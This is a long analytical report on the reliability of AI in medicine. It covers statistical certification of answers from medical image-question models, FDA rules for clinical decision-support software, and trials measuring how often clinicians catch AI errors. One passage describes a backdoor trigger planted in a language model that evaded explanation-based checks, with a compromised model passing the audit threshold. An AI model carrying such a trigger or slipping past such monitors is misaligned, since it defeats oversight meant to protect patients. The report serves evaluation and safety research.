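The study tested five general-purpose models, small by current standards, that a hospital could run on its own computers if it cannot send images outside. Their accuracy ranged from 31% to 72% across models and datasets. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. The study used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing.

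They compared nine confidence scores, including four from probes trained on everyday photographs. They also retrained two of the probes on medical questions, using half of the local labels for training and the other half to set the threshold. The table shows the share of answers a hospital could accept at a 20% tolerance. "Pooled" means one threshold applies to all five models.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Pooled, best original score | Pooled, best retrained probe | Best single model |
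|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 60.9% | 11.5% | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| PATH-VQA | 39.5% | 0% | 11.4% | 30.7% |

A hospital would normally use one model, so the last column is closer to practice, but it overstates performance because it shows the best of many combinations. Labels are sometimes better used to set the threshold than to retrain the model. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, one model could have 48.7% of its answers accepted if all the labels were used to set the threshold, but only 5.1% if half were used for retraining. With 250 or fewer labelled questions, no pooled threshold passed on any dataset.

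At a 10% tolerance, none of the 77 pooled combinations in the main analysis passed, although one random draw passed in a further analysis that divided the labels unevenly. Some single models passed at 10%, with up to 26.9% of answers accepted on SLAKE. At 5%, none of the 462 pooled or single-model combinations passed. More accurate models would probably do better, since the most accurate models in the study generally had the most answers accepted. An error rate of 20% would be far too high for most clinical answers that nobody reviews, and the researchers describe their tolerances as illustrative.

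The guarantees held when a threshold could be certified. Across the label budgets, the error rate for single models exceeded the 20% tolerance in one of 210 tests, where it was 20.3%. These rates depend on the marking of the answers by another AI model, gpt-5-mini. It agreed with a non-expert person on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers, but no clinician checked its marking. The main analysis also counts all errors equally, although missing a tumour is worse than naming the wrong type of scan.

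Counting related answers as separate evidence can overstate such a guarantee. Five models often fail on the same question. When the researchers treated the models' answers as independent, one probe appeared to certify 26.9% of SLAKE answers instead of 6.0%, and the error rate on new questions was 20.9%, above the tolerance. SLAKE's questions also concern only 180 images. With images counted instead of questions, none of the original scores passed, though the best retrained probe still covered 30.6% of answers. A hospital that calibrates on several questions per patient should therefore count patients rather than questions.

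### New patients and the answer in hand

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration cases. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat sicker patients, the next question is no longer equally likely to be any of the 200, so the calculation doesn't apply. The hospital then has to label new cases and set the threshold again. Since the sepsis alarm's performance varied so much between hospitals, hospitals shouldn't assume that a threshold certified at one will work at another.

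Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured how a related guarantee fails over time. Their method gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on Telegram messages from January 2026 about the war in Ukraine. The sets included the right answer 93% of the time in January but only 82% in May, as the news changed. Confident errors rose from 2% to 9%. On a small dataset of breast tumour measurements, the sets included the right answer only between 64% and 73% of the time for two models on the cases least like their training data.

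Even if nothing changes, a bound on the average error rate does not certify any particular answer. The error rate on hard questions can be several times the average, as in the example of scans from patients with metal implants. An answer that barely reaches the threshold is also likely to be less reliable than the average accepted answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues state that their guarantee "says nothing about any individual answer". A hospital could certify hard questions separately, but their method would require at least 168 accepted calibration answers to those questions for a 5% tolerance.

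A confidence score may also miss a fault that a doctor would want to know about. Replacing the images with blank ones removed 61% of the correct answers, so the models did generally use the images. But some answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the medical image with unrelated photographs, which suggests that the model had not relied on the image. None of the trained probes gave these answers lower confidence. A program that saw only the text of the question was also better than any of the original probes at predicting which answers would be right.

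### Certifying explanations separately

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that tests of a model's predictions cannot detect some faults. Their proof compares two models that differ only in how they treat one input, which is always zero in the test data. One model ignores this input and the other gives it a large weight. Both models give the same answers to the test cases, so they have the same accuracy and statistical guarantees. If the input is not zero in use, the second model fails. In a simulation, its accuracy fell from 82% to 41%. A medical equivalent might be a mark that only a new scanner adds to its images.

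They therefore propose certifying a model's explanations as well. A tester measures how much each input influences the model and checks that these influences stay close to a reference pattern. The *competence envelope* is the range of conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations pass. Outside that range, the system should withhold its answer, pass the case to a person or use a simpler model. The heparin contaminant supports the general idea, because it passed a test of what heparin does and chemists found it only by examining its structure.

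The proof is correct but applies only to tests in which the hidden input stays inactive. A hospital that tested images from several scanners might find the fault without looking inside the model. Looking inside can also miss a fault. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in a language model, and attacks using the phrase then succeeded almost every time, but checking the model's explanations on ordinary text did not reveal the trigger. In a similar attack on a simpler model, the success rate rose from 28% to 88% while measured accuracy improved. The explanation measure rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the researchers' limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed.

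Most of the experiments involved predicting which social media posts would spread or attract votes. Withholding the riskiest 30% of answers reduced the error rate from 29% to 23% on Telegram and from 32% to 27% on Reddit. These reductions are useful but not guaranteed under new conditions. The method in the medical image study does guarantee an error rate, but it cannot detect when conditions have changed. A hospital could combine the two approaches, but it cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, so the supplier or an outside auditor would have to certify the explanations.

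### Showing reliability to the user

When a system does answer, the user still has to decide how far to rely on it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to help users decide. They recruited 272 American adults online and asked them to judge from a short table of facts whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants received advice from an AI system that was correct for 32 of the 40 people.

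| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Showing accuracy for similar people or the confidence score significantly improved decisions compared with having no AI, but showing overall accuracy did not. The improvements were small, at one or two more correct answers out of 40. The group that saw accuracy for similar people scored only 2.5 points higher than the group that saw the suggestion alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

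Both signals also misled people when they were high for a wrong suggestion. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the signals were low for four and high for the other four. Compared with participants who saw the suggestion alone, those who also saw a signal were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the signal was low and more likely to follow it when the signal was high. When the signal was high, the odds of following the wrong suggestion were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with accuracy for similar people, but the difference between these two was not significant.

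*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to recommend how AI should present its reliability to doctors. The abstract credits the information about similar cases but does not mention that confidence scores worked at least as well. It also describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", but the original results show that in those cases the information made people more likely to accept the error.

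The participants were not clinicians, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do. A hospital may also have too few similar cases to estimate a model's accuracy on them precisely. If a model was right in 17 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on them could be from about 62% to 97%.

In a puzzle task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI. Adding probabilities, heatmaps or explanations to the AI's answer made no significant difference, possibly because people who are poor at a task have no better answer of their own to use when the AI seems unsure. People judging incomes, by contrast, were nearly as accurate as the AI. A family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph is more like the people doing the puzzles. For that doctor, a system that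 withholds a doubtful result and refers the patient to a specialist may be more useful than one that shows the result with a confidence of 60%.

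## The US rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, provided that the professional using it can review the reasons for its recommendations. For example, a family doctor can check whether a recommended drug matches a published guideline, but cannot check an AI reading of a retinal photograph.

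### The exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act, and the text is now in section 360j(o) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code. It covers any software function that meets four criteria:

1. **Signals:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
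3. **Recommendations:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Review:** it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the intent is not for the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient.

These criteria concern what the software is intended to do, so a supplier can meet the review criterion even if busy doctors never open the page that explains the software's recommendations.

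The FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale. Software that fails any of the criteria is usually a device, and the FDA can demand evidence such as the IDx-DR trial. The law thus treats a check at the point of use as an alternative to certification before sale. Medicines require both, since a pharmacist's checks never excuse the manufacturer from testing.

Not all software fits neatly into one of the two alternatives. A radiologist can check an AI reading against the scan, but the software is still a device because it analyses an image. Some devices also reach the market without FDA review, because the agency exempts them or chooses not to enforce the requirements.

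The exemption applies to each function separately, so a hospital's record system may contain both an exempt guideline tool and a regulated alarm. The FDA cannot regulate the guideline tool as a device, but it can consider how the tool affects the alarm.

The FDA can also withdraw the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, it must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. It must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's output. Since the FDA does not see test results for exempt software before sale, evidence of harm would probably have to come from hospitals, researchers or injured patients.

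### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The statute does not define "basis" or specify how much a professional must be able to see. The FDA set out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which it replaced on January 6, 2026, with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It reissued the current version on January 29 to delete leftover wording about urgent decisions. Neither version is binding, and a supplier can satisfy the statute in another way.

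| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | No general rule; the FDA will not enforce for some longer-term scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and review criteria | Fail the review criterion |
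| Description of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include the logic |

In 2022 the FDA expected software to offer the professional options. A tool that named one treatment did not meet this expectation because, in the agency's view, it directed the professional instead of advising. The agency added that people may be more prone to automation bias when they see one answer instead of a list. In 2026 it dropped this point without explanation but kept a warning that urgency increases automation bias.

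The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". It gives examples of tools for which it will not enforce device requirements, and one of them recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Many infections could be treated with any of several antibiotics, so the agency may be planning to apply the condition loosely. Such a tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcing the requirements without a new law.

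The change for risk scores is larger. Under the 2022 guidance, a calculator that estimated a patient's risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and smoking counted as a device. The FDA now lists a similar calculator among the tools it will not regulate. Such a calculator remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic variants with no established relevance.

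Considering time-critical decisions only under the review criterion rarely changes the result, since software has to meet all four criteria, but it gives a better reason for it. Urgent advice can still be advice, but the professional lacks time to check it. The FDA sets no cut-off for urgency. It treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but not a prediction of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. It also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without naming a period. A supplier whose tool predicts events over the next two weeks would have to guess whether the FDA would consider it time-critical.

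### What the supplier should disclose

To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that a supplier state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. The supplier should describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, with the results of validation studies and enough detail about the data for professionals to judge whether it represents their patients. The software's output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

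Most of this was already in the 2022 version. The new wording on method matters most for opaque models, because a supplier can describe a model's general approach even when nobody can follow its logic well enough to summarise it. The FDA now also advises suppliers to show the most important information first and make the rest available, so that they don't overload users.

Two of the agency's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a tool is a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool meets the review criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarizes each study's strength and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool leaves out the full reports and does not identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

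Neither version has separate rules for AI. The current one mentions AI once, listing "AI/ML techniques" alongside expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches a supplier might describe. The 2022 version contained the same list.

The example closest to an opaque model is an algorithm, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA says it fails the review criterion because the supplier does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail on whether the validation data was independent, and does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation. A supplier could apparently correct all three faults without making the model itself easier to follow.

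If both guideline passages and validation studies count as the "basis" of a recommendation, the word covers two different things. A guideline passage is a reason to give this patient this drug, while a validation study is evidence that the software is usually right, much like the evidence a regulator would examine. A doctor who reads the study is personally assessing the upstream assurance, which most of the Dutch clinicians interviewed about AI felt unable to do.

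### Two tools, four criteria

Suppose a doctor is choosing a blood pressure medicine for a patient with diabetes. A tool reads the diagnoses, blood results and allergies in the patient's record and lists three suitable drugs, with the guideline passage that supports each one.

In an emergency department, another doctor sees a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 12 hours. A model calculated it from the patient's age, first vital signs and first blood results, and the score comes with no explanation.

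| Criterion | Guideline tool | Emergency risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Meets it, because recorded results are not signals | Meets it with single measurements, but would fail with hourly readings |
| Information | Meets it | Meets it with single measurements |
| Recommendations | Meets it with a list of options | Fails, because the score is a specific output |
| Review | Meets it if the supplier discloses enough | Fails, because the doctor has no reasons to review and no time to review them |
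| Result | Not a device | Device |

The guideline tool resembles the FDA's example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure. To meet the review criterion, that software identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing.

Small changes would make the blood pressure tool a device. It would fail the signals criterion if it analysed readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It would fail the recommendation criterion if it advised patients instead of professionals or if it named only one drug, although the FDA might choose not to enforce the device requirements in the single-drug case.

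The doctor can open a cited passage and check in a minute or so whether it applies to the patient. This exposes a wrong citation, but it does not show whether the tool has overlooked a warning against the drug.

Adding an explanation would not qualify the emergency score for the exemption, because an urgent use is enough to fail the review criterion. Even a point score that a doctor could add up by hand would fail if the software presented it for an urgent decision. But if the supplier changed the prediction to the risk of a heart attack over the next ten years and disclosed the inputs, data and validation, the FDA might well decline to regulate it, even if the model were just as opaque as before.

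The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts staff, as the Epic alarm does. Classifying an alarm as a device creates duties for its supplier but does not require a hospital to test the alarm on its own patients, so classification alone would not have closed the gap that the Michigan study exposed.

### The case for lighter regulation

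Critics of the 2022 guidance thought that the FDA had gone beyond the statute. BioWorld reports in *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that the lawyer Brad Thompson objected to the test for time-critical decisions, which Congress had not written into the law. He argued that such additions restricted developers and the doctors who use their products. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the critics, who included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the extra conditions held back useful software.

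The objection to the test for urgency is only partly convincing. The statute does not mention urgency, but it requires that the professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, which someone with no time cannot do. The objection to the rule on single recommendations is stronger. If only one drug is suitable, naming it is more helpful than listing options, and a supplier might add poor alternatives just to avoid regulation.

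Lighter regulation can also get useful tools to doctors sooner. FDA clearance can take months, as it did for one update of IDx-DR, and a small company with a simple risk calculator may not be able to afford the wait or the paperwork. If the alternative is a doctor estimating the risk from memory, delay can hurt patients too. The FDA described its January changes as part of an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*).

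Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, but that description also covers new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, both from the same week. For decision support alone, "incremental" is fair for most tools but understates the change for risk scores.

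### The case against relying on review

A displayed rationale may not be the model's actual basis for a recommendation. A language model could choose a drug because the drug appears often in its training data, and then find a guideline passage that supports the choice. The doctor would be reviewing a justification written after the choice. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) raised the related question of whether such software can explain its recommendations in terms a doctor can understand.

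A supplier could test for this by changing the guideline passage and checking whether the recommendation changes, much as the study of medical image questions did by swapping the images. The FDA's guidance does not call for such a test.

How much this matters depends on the tool. If a current guideline supports the drug for this patient, the doctor has a good reason to prescribe it, regardless of how the model found it. But the doctor usually has no independent way to confirm a risk score. A list of influential variables may make the score look reasonable even if the model has learned a misleading pattern, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

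The FDA also assumes in its guidance that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation. In its examples of exempt tools, it writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". But time may be short even when the decision is not urgent. An oncologist with 20 minutes for an appointment is unlikely to read the full reports of several trials. The agency notes that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but does not specify which.

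The safety of an exempt tool depends partly on how many of its errors professionals catch. Suppose doctors follow an FDA-reviewed tool without checking, and it recommends the wrong drug for 20 of every 1,000 patients, while an exempt tool does so for 50. To keep patients as safe with the exempt tool, doctors would have to catch 30 of its 50 errors, or 60%, without rejecting good recommendations. A supplier that follows the guidance should disclose its validation results, so a hospital might learn how often the tool is wrong. But the hospital would usually not learn how often doctors notice the errors, which researchers have measured only in experiments.

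### Developments since January 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which does not change the policy on decision support. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is also considering whether users know enough to evaluate an output independently, an approach it notes appears consistent with the review criterion. The same output could therefore pose different risks when used by a generalist than by a specialist.

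The FDA's discussion paper treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. This is a problem for the recommendation criterion, which puts a function in one category or the other, because a chatbot may begin with general information about chest pain and end by telling the doctor what to prescribe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency would assess realistic conversations as a whole, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive.

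The agency is also considering evaluating these devices somewhat like doctors, with standard tests of competence followed by confirmation in clinical settings. One way to confirm performance is to run the device silently alongside normal care, as two of the sepsis studies did. Innolitics lists automation bias among the things the tests could examine. Such tests would replace part of the presumption in the decision-support guidance with evidence, but only for software that counts as a device.

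The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, favours this because studies before launch are expensive and test only one version. Monitoring would catch faults that appear later, but patients would bear more of the early risk, and few hospitals monitor their models continuously.

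The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October, the FDA included AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has asked Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan. It would give hospitals that can test a model on their own patients a third route, in addition to the two in the 2016 law.

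## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

To find out how often clinicians notice that a recommendation is wrong, researchers give them AI advice that contains known errors.

### Planted errors in six cases

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation on each case, and could also use conventional resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

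*NEJM AI* published the trial in April 2026. The table shows the results from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The reasoning score covers the diagnoses a doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps the doctor proposed.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
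|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) gives the two groups' accuracy as 76% and 90%. Those figures match the trial's results for first-choice diagnoses, not its main score, where the gap was smaller.

Both rows average over all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the whole gap comes from the flawed cases, and doctors got about 62% of those diagnoses right instead of about 90%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so accuracy probably fell further among those who read the flawed advice.

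Every participant had the AI training, so the trial could not test Ashoo's further conclusion that training made no difference. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem.

The trial also had no group without AI. Some doctors who missed a diagnosis after receiving flawed advice would have missed it on their own. The flawed advice did not cause their errors, but they still scored lower than colleagues who received sound advice. Part of the gap therefore reflects the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show how large that part is.

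### Doctors with and without AI

Trials that do compare doctors with and without AI often find that those with AI do better. In another trial by the same team, which included 58 doctors, those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those with conventional resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where the lead researcher works.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model. Doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, and took about the same time per case. The model alone scored higher, which suggests that the doctors left much of its help unused.

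AI has also helped with images from real patients. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that AI corrected junior doctors' diagnoses in 4.1% of cases and turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in 1.5%. The doctors missed 129 fractures without AI and 100 with it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to see where such gains come from. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 dermatology exam questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and gives the passages to a language model, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

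| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

When CORA was wrong, physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions (34%). In all 31, they had already chosen it before they saw CORA's answer and sources. This suggests that physicians caught errors mainly by already knowing the answer.

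CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have done better by always copying it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Results from exam questions are a weak argument for removing the physician, because the questions supply all the necessary facts. A physician with a real patient has to find out the facts first, and may notice something that never reaches the software.

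The gain from CORA may also be smaller than it looks. Some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second attempt anyway, and the study had no control group that tried again without CORA. It also used only questions for which CORA had classified its retrieved text as sufficient.

### Finding the errors

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* directly measured how often junior clinicians detected hallucinations (statements that the facts or the source material do not support) in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

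If every clinician had a 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination and saw 12 of them, about 13% would catch none by chance alone, so the 13% who caught none need not be unusually careless. The result for high stakes is more worrying, because hospitals often assume that staff check more carefully when a mistake could be fatal.

A detection rate also needs a false alarm rate beside it, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) reports both for 137 general-practice trainees in China, who judged ChatGPT-4o's answers to a medical exam. Half of the answers were sound and half were flawed. The typical trainee rejected 26% of the flawed answers and 14% of the sound ones. Overall, the trainees judged 55% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

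The study also calculates d′, a measure of how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(share of sound answers accepted) − z(share of flawed answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The typical rates give 1.08 − 0.64 = 0.44, close to the study's average of 0.39. A value of zero would mean that trainees could not tell sound answers from flawed ones. Someone who accepted 86% of sound answers and 14% of flawed ones would score 2.16.

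ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% of all the exam questions correctly but only 57% of those about clinical cases. It made errors most often on these questions, and the trainees were also worst at judging its answers to them.

### How many errors get through

If a share r of outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones, the share that gets through is

r × (1 − d)

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 15.8% of those. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and reviewers catch about 32 and miss 168, so about 1.7% of all outputs are still wrong after review. A supplier could achieve the same result without review by reducing its error rate from 2% to 1.7%. For only 0.5% of outputs to be wrong after review, reviewers would have to catch 75% of the errors.

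The formula leaves out the harm that people do by rejecting good advice. If a share f of right outputs still leads to a wrong decision, the total share of wrong decisions is

r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × f

In the CORA experiment, CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time, and physicians corrected 34% of those errors. When CORA was right, physicians still gave a wrong final answer 10.4% of the time. Overall, 17.4% of final answers were wrong: 8.3% where physicians failed to correct CORA, and 9.1% where CORA had been right. Telling physicians to be more sceptical might therefore have reduced the first kind of error and increased the second.

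False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose the trainees in China reviewed 1,000 answers, of which 20 were wrong. At the rates in the study, they would doubt 5 of the 20 wrong answers and 137 of the 980 sound ones, so only about one doubt in 27 would be justified. People will probably stop acting on their doubts if those doubts are nearly always groundless.

The 15.8% figure could differ with other clinicians, models or error rates. The participants were junior, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, which lowers r, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would also lower d. In the trial with planted errors, half of the cases in one group had flawed advice. Clinicians who see an error once in 50 outputs may check less closely.

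Other differences could make detection better in practice. A real patient, unlike an invented one, can mention an allergy or get worse on the wrong drug. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist may also catch what the doctor missed. But their checks may depend on the same AI-written information, so a hospital shouldn't count them as fully independent.

### Explanations and citations

Early evidence on whether showing doctors the reasons for an AI's output helps them catch errors was discouraging. In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with the help of AI. A deliberately biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

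Written explanations from language models have since given mixed results. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three equal groups and had them answer 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that the students got 21% right with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount.

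The students had not yet started their main clinical training, and 21% is about what guessing would give if the questions had five options. About 64% of all answers in the misleading group were the wrong option that the explanation supported, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Students therefore often followed wrong explanations, but correct ones barely changed their answers. This difference is hard to explain unless the correct and misleading explanations differed in how clearly they pointed to an option. Misleading explanations clearly harm novices, but the claim that correct ones do not help them would need another experiment to confirm.

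Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead than laypeople or medical students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. With explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

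The CORA experiment suggests that citations can still mislead qualified physicians. Participants rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own answer.

| Situation | At least one passage rated supportive | No passage rated supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
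| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians had the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so failing to open the sources cannot explain the result. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and some physicians apparently did not notice when one fell short. But the second row covers only 48 decisions. The causation could also be reversed, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. An experiment that varied the quality of the citations could settle this.

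Explanations help more when readers can follow the argument themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for American law schools. They scored 72.5% with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone, while the model scored 60%. Even with explanations, they corrected fewer than half of its errors. A drug recommendation is harder to check this way, because a valid argument can rest on a false statement about a trial.

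*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on AI but did not improve their average accuracy. When the explanations were persuasive, people took longer to decide and fewer of them outperformed the AI.

### What a full check costs

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps. Suppose the software recommends a blood thinner for a patient with severe kidney disease and cites a trial.

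1. **The source:** the doctor confirms that the trial exists and contains the result that the answer attributes to it.
2. **The reading:** the doctor checks that the answer interprets the trial correctly. If the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, its result may not apply.
3. **The conclusion:** the doctor decides whether the recommendation follows from all the evidence, and whether it suits this patient.

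*Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 did better than senior residents on an orthopaedic exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. It did this for right answers as well as wrong ones, so checking an answer does not settle whether its references are sound, or vice versa.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports documentary support for 60% to 65% of the judgements that language models made, with GPT-5 at 64.3%, and classifies about 35% to 37% as hallucinations. Ashoo presents these as medical assessments, but they appear to be ratings of the risk of bias in published studies. Some unsupported judgements agreed with those of human reviewers, so the figures don't show that a third of the judgements were mistaken. However, someone who tried to trace each judgement to its source would often find no support for it.

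Little direct research exists on the third step. Ashoo points out that an answer's conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is accurate, for example because the answer omits a better trial that found the opposite.

Checking all three steps can take as long as answering the question unaided. Suppose a doctor working alone would need 5 minutes to find the evidence, 10 to read it and 5 to decide, or 20 in total. With an AI answer, the doctor spends 1 minute reading the answer and 2 opening its sources, but still needs 10 to read them properly and 5 to decide, which adds up to 18. Searching for evidence that the answer left out adds another 5 minutes, bringing the total to 23.

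Looking for every error in an AI-written summary can take a long time. In a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Labelling for research is more thorough than anything a busy ward needs, but the time it takes suggests why doctors usually check less thoroughly.

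A quick check takes less time per output but not necessarily less time per error caught. If reviewers spend 2 minutes on each of 10,000 outputs, they work for 333 hours. At the rates in the earlier example, they catch 32 errors, so they spend more than ten hours for each error caught. That time could be worth spending to catch fatal drug errors but not minor slips in wording.

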